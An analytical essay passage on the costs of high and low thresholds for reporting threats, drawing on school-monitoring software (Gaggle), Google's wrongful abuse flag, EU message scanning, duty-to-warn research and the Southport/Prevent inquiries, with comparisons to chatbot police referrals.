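AI companies largely keep the error rates of their police referrals secret, so the closest comparable figures come from schools. Thousands of American school districts use software such as Gaggle or Lightspeed Alert to search what pupils write on school accounts and devices. Lurye (2025) obtained records from Lawrence, Kansas, for the Associated Press investigation *Schools are using AI to spy on students*. Gaggle had sent the district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them nonissues. Homework set off over 200 false alarms.

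If about a third of the alerts were worth attention, the software was far more precise than the hypothetical attack detector discussed earlier, whose flags were mostly false. But school officials count many milder problems as worth attention, which are much more common than planned attacks. The records also don't show how many pupils in danger the software missed. Officials in Lawrence say it has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, which would be a substantial benefit if most of those threats were real.

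A false alarm can do a pupil very little harm or a great deal, depending on how adults respond. In another district, Gaggle issued alerts about nearly 2,200 pupils in a year, about 10 percent of enrolment, according to Value The Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. Staff called one girl to the principal's office over a short story with a mildly violent scene. She was glad the school was being careful but thought it could be "a bit much". A counsellor in the district welcomed such meetings as a chance to get to know pupils.

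In August 2023, friends of a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When one asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle flagged it, and police arrested her before the morning was over. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and she could not speak to her parents until the next day. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest, a psychologist's assessment and 20 days at a different school.

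Tennessee had just passed a law that required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school had misused the software, which he meant to catch problems before the police had to be involved. Patterson has a commercial interest in blaming the customer. Still, the case shows what can happen when a law requires a severe response to threats and the software that detects them has a low threshold. A person who read the surrounding messages could have recognised the joke.

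Alerts can also lead to medical intervention. In Polk County, Florida, a district of more than 100,000 pupils, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations under a state law on mental health examinations, or about one for every seven alerts. Some of these pupils may have been close to suicide, and the alert may have saved them. But Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic and damaging. Cheon and colleagues cite a similar warning by Marks (2019) that automated detection of suicide risk on social media can lead to confrontations with the police and unnecessary hospitalisation. Without follow-up of the 72 pupils, nobody can say how many benefited from the examination or learned from it to hide their feelings.

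### A father's photographs and the EU's message scanning

Images can mislead a reviewer, even though they usually need less context than words. In February 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video consultation. His phone copied the photographs to Google's servers, where software flagged them as child abuse. Google closed his account and reported him. The police obtained a warrant for his searches, messages, location history and files, and concluded that he had committed no crime.

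Kashmir Hill described the case in the New York Times in August 2022. Google refused to restore the account even after the police had cleared the father, so he lost years of emails and photographs. He also lost his Google phone number, and the investigator could not reach him by phone or email. Hill found a second father, in Houston, with a similar experience. Google has human reviewers check such images, but a reviewer who sees only the picture cannot know that a nurse asked for it. Once the police had explained the context, the company had no good reason to keep the account closed.

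The EU has debated the same risk for private messages. Since 2021, a temporary exemption from its confidentiality rules has let email and messaging providers voluntarily scan messages for child abuse. In 2022 the European Commission proposed permanent rules under which authorities could order providers to scan. The member states dropped compulsory scanning from their own position in November 2025, but agreement on permanent rules has taken so long that the exemption, due to expire in April 2026, needed another extension. Euronews reports that the EU has extended it until 2028.

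Scanning accuracy depends on what the software looks for. Programs such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA compare an image with a list of known abuse images. In its case for the 2022 proposal, the Commission cited an estimate of at most one false match in 50 billion. New images are harder to detect, and grooming, in which an adult tries to win a child's trust for sexual purposes, is harder still. For grooming, the Commission cited an accuracy figure of 88 percent from Microsoft, which built the tool. At that rate, reviewers would clear about 12 of every 100 flagged conversations. The grooming figure is the most relevant to chatbots because it concerns text.

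Police figures look much worse than the test results. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received about 205,700 reports from the American clearing house NCMEC in 2024 and judged about 48 percent of them irrelevant under German criminal law. Irish police received 4,192 such reports in 2020. They confirmed abuse material in about 20 percent and classed about 11 percent as false positives, according to figures obtained by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties.

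These percentages do not measure the software's error rate, because a report may concern an image that is illegal in the United States but not in Germany, or may lack information that the police need. Most of the Irish reports, for example, were neither confirmed nor false. The distinction may matter little to the people reported, because the police have received their private images either way. In its 2023 review of the exemption, the Commission could not say definitively whether the scanning was proportionate, because companies and member states had supplied too little comparable data.

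### Duty-to-warn laws and homicide

A low threshold might cause some of the violence it is meant to prevent. Griffin Edwards tested this in *Doing Their Duty* (2014), a study of American laws that require therapists to warn or protect people whom a patient threatens. States adopted such laws at different times after the *Tarasoff* decision, and some never did. Edwards compared changes in homicide rates in states that introduced a mandatory duty with changes elsewhere, controlling for lasting differences between states and for national trends. He found that mandatory laws raised homicides by about 5 percent.

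Edwards suggests that patients who know about the law may conceal violent thoughts or avoid therapy, and that therapists may avoid patients who could make them liable. Either way, a dangerous person goes untreated. Both explanations are plausible, but the study measured homicides, not what patients said or which patients therapists accepted.

The size of the effect, a 5 percent rise in homicides, is a reason to doubt it. The United States had roughly 20,000 homicides a year in much of the period when states were adopting these laws, so a rise of that size nationwide would have meant about 1,000 more deaths a year. If people with serious mental illness commit a tenth of homicides, the number they commit would have to rise by half to produce that increase. People without serious mental illness also see therapists, which makes the result somewhat less surprising, but a small part of the population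 would still have had to change its behaviour a great deal.

The method has weaknesses too. Homicide rose and fell sharply in the 1980s and 1990s, at different times in different places, partly because of the market for crack cocaine. If states with mandatory laws had worse increases for other reasons, the laws would seem responsible. Researchers have also learned since 2014 that this kind of comparison can give misleading averages when places adopt a law at different times and its effect changes over the years. The result also depends on classifying each state's law correctly, which is difficult when a court decision leaves the duty unclear.

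The study is therefore weak evidence for the 5 percent figure, but better evidence against assuming that a duty to report saves lives. It also has limited application to chatbots because the duty it examined falls on therapists. Patients can ask a therapist what will remain confidential, and a therapist who fears liability can turn a patient away. A chatbot company can't choose its users so easily, but making its chatbot end conversations about violence sooner could have a similar effect.

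### Southport and the Prevent programme

The best-documented recent case of a threshold that was too high, at least as officials applied it, comes from Britain. On 29 July 2024, an attacker killed three girls at a dance class in Southport and tried to kill eight other children and two adults. Between 2019 and 2021, schools had referred him three times to Prevent, a government programme that tries to stop people from becoming terrorists.

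Specially trained police officers assess each referral. By law, they can send a case to a Channel panel only if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the person is "vulnerable to being drawn into terrorism". At the panel, local agencies decide whether to offer support, which the person can refuse. According to The Political Quarterly, the first Southport referral came after the boy admitted taking a knife to his former school many times, intending to stab someone. He had also searched the internet for school massacres. The police saw no counter-terrorism concern, and his case never reached a panel.

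The threatened harm was serious enough on any reasonable scale, and there was a weapon as well as a stated intention. But the police could not find a fixed ideology. In practice, they applied a test of motive, which excluded a boy who was dangerous for other reasons.

The official reviews differ on what went wrong with that test. A rapid review after the attack found high compliance with the policies of the time but a possible over-emphasis on ideology. The Home Office's *Prevent Thresholds Review* (2025) examined six decision points, from a teacher's first concern to the closure of a case by a Channel panel. It found the thresholds fit for purpose and generally well understood, but it also found that practitioners might focus too much on ideology and were sometimes unsure whether to refer people fascinated by mass violence. In *Lessons for Prevent* (2025), David Anderson, then the interim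 Prevent commissioner, described three opportunities to move the boy towards Channel. He recommended that Prevent remain open to people fascinated by extreme violence.

The Southport Inquiry (2026), chaired by Adrian Fulford, concluded that the police should have sent the case to Channel all three times, given what they should have known. In *The Southport Inquiry*, a statement to Parliament in April 2026, Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood said that rejecting the boy for lack of a fixed ideology had gone against the guidance of the time. She added that the thresholds were unclear and that officials had applied the guidance inconsistently. These findings are hard to reconcile with a high level of compliance, unless the police followed the procedure but misunderstood the criterion. Staff may therefore apply a higher threshold than the written one, and an organisation that audits only its paperwork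 will not notice the difference.

Officials had also judged each referral separately. As an invented example, suppose the odds that a pupil will carry out an attack are 1 in 10,000, and each referral multiplies those odds by 20. One referral raises the probability to only 0.2 percent, but two raise it to about 4 percent and three to about 44 percent. The true increase would be smaller because real referrals are not independent; a school may report the same behaviour twice. Even so, an assessor who considers each referral separately ignores most of the evidence.

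The inquiry blamed more than the Prevent threshold. Its most important conclusion was that agencies had repeatedly passed the risk to each other and none took responsibility for it. Prevent dealt with terrorism and children's services concentrated on harm to the boy, so the danger he posed to others was outside both remits. A lower threshold for one agency would not have solved this, because another referral is useful only if whoever receives it has the power and the duty to act.

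A murder can also follow a case that met the threshold. Ali Harbi Ali, who killed the MP David Amess in 2021, was accepted into Channel as a teenager, and the panel closed his case in 2015. Officials failed in how they handled his case after accepting him.

### What a lower Prevent threshold would cost

Prevent has received far more referrals than it could or should turn into interventions. According to the Home Office's *Response to Lord Anderson's 'Lessons for Prevent' Report* (2026), the police assessed more than 66,000 referrals in the ten years to March 2025. Channel panels considered over 12,850 of these cases (about one in five), and more than 5,700 people agreed to receive support (about one for every twelve referrals).

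Some of the other people referred needed help with their mental health or protection from abuse, and others may have refused the support a panel offered, so not all of those referrals were false alarms. The 5,700 interventions also cannot be counted as 5,700 prevented attacks, because most of these people might never have become violent. The totals show how cases moved through the programme, but not its false-alarm or missed-case rates.

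Lowering the entry threshold can cause assessors to miss dangerous cases later. The Thresholds Review found that a surge in referrals after Southport had put staff under pressure and left them less able to consider each one thoroughly. Many practitioners had become more risk-averse, particularly about cases without a clear ideology. The review warned that widening Prevent's remit would require significant investment. If a programme doubles its referrals without hiring more assessors, they have half as much time for each case and may overlook the additional dangerous people among the harmless ones.

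The government has nevertheless made it easier to refer people to Prevent and harder to close their cases. Under guidance published in February 2026, a referral does not need a clear ideology. A senior police officer must now approve closing the case of anyone who has been referred more than once. This addresses the failure to consider the Southport referrals together, but it also gives staff a reason to keep doubtful cases open, because closing one takes more effort and exposes a named officer to blame.

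The Home Office has also begun to address people who are dangerous but outside Prevent's remit. Nine local authorities piloted a scheme that followed people who had left Prevent but still posed a risk of violence or had a worrying interest in it. The pilot handled around 50 cases in 12 months. The scheme is more promising than widening the definition of terrorism, because someone has to check that another service has taken over. The letter has no information on whether the scheme reduced violence, and 50 cases would be far too few to measure an effect on attacks.

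The UK government has accepted all the Southport inquiry's recommendations for central government. The inquiry's second phase, due to end in spring 2027, will examine how the state should manage people fixated on violence. It may consider restricting or monitoring a child's internet access once the risk to others passes "a significant threshold", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Southport inquiry finds fundamental failure by any organisation or multi-agency arrangement*. The Home Office is also working with technology companies to find people at risk of engaging with illegal terrorist content and refer them to Prevent before they commit an offence. That would bring Prevent closer to the police referrals AI companies already make, although Prevent's support is voluntary.

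### Why the two costs are measured unequally

The evidence on high thresholds comes mostly from inquiries, which can call witnesses and spend months on one attacker's history. No comparable inquiry followed the arrest of the girl in Tennessee, partly because a massacre is much graver, but also because some outcomes leave hardly any trace.

| Decision | An attack was coming | No attack was coming |
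|---|---|---|
| Report the person | If the police prevent it, nobody can be sure that it would have happened | The person suffers an investigation that few others hear about |
| Do not report | The attack happens, and investigators trace the decision | Nothing happens, and nobody has a reason to review the decision |

The table does not include people who stop confiding, because they leave no message for a reviewer to assess. Suppose, for illustration, that fear of police referrals led to 100 additional suicides a year in the United States. Random variation could easily move the country's annual total of about 49,000 suicides by 200, so the national figures would not reveal the additional deaths, even though 100 is more than twelve times the number of people murdered at Tumbler Ridge. The figures would not reveal 100 lives saved by referrals either.

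Once an attack has happened, hindsight bias makes the earlier warnings look clearer than they were. Susan and Gary LaBine demonstrated this in 1996 using descriptions of a therapist treating a potentially dangerous patient. Participants who were told that the patient became violent were more likely to consider the violence foreseeable and the therapist negligent than those who read the same facts with a different outcome or none. An inquiry can reduce this bias by having assessors read the attacker's file alongside similar files of people who never attacked anyone, without telling them which is which.

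After Southport, the Home Office reopened old Prevent cases to check whether officials had handled them correctly and whether the risk had changed. Such a review can find other dangerous people the programme dismissed. It would give a fairer picture of the threshold if it also looked for people the programme had troubled for no good reason.

An inquiry must also estimate what would have happened if officials had acted. In March 2022, police found the future Southport attacker on a bus with a knife. Fulford concluded in the Southport Inquiry that if they had taken his history into account, they would have arrested him and found ricin seeds and an al Qaeda manual, according to V2 Radio's *Axel Rudakubana's parents could have prevented Southport attack, inquiry finds*. This estimate is unusually well supported because a search would have found physical evidence of a crime.

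It is much less certain what sending him to Channel in 2019 would have achieved. He could have refused support, his parents did not co-operate with the authorities, and the attack was almost five years away. The *Prevent Learning Review* by Prevent Watch, a group critical of the programme, also disputes that the police lost their chance to oversee him because he never reached Channel. A panel would still have brought the agencies together, which might have exposed the gaps between them. That is a good reason to think a referral was worth making, but it falls well short of showing that a referral would have saved the girls.

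The inquiry into the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing, which killed 22 people, found that the security service MI5 had missed a significant opportunity to act on intelligence about the bomber. But it concluded only that there was a realistic possibility of obtaining further intelligence, which might have led to actions that prevented the attack. The bomber was one of more than 20,000 people whom MI5 had previously investigated and set aside. A search of those records had flagged him for further review, and officials were due to discuss the results nine days after the attack.

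The same uncertainty applies to reports that companies did make. The woman arrested in Florida over her messages to Claude may have been about to attack the sheriff's office, or she may have been using the chatbot as a diary, as she said. Because she was arrested, no one can observe what she would have done otherwise. Researchers could learn more from groups of cases, for instance by comparing people just above a company's referral threshold with people just below it. But attacks are so rare that even thousands of cases might contain none, and a company that believed someone was about to kill could not ethically withhold a report for an experiment.

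Organisations therefore tend to adjust thresholds in response to errors they can see. After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI loosened its criteria and publicly defended the change, and after Southport, Britain made Prevent cases harder to close. Both changes may be right, but a missed attack creates pressure within weeks to lower a threshold, and there would be no such pressure to raise it if a thousand people quietly stopped asking for help.
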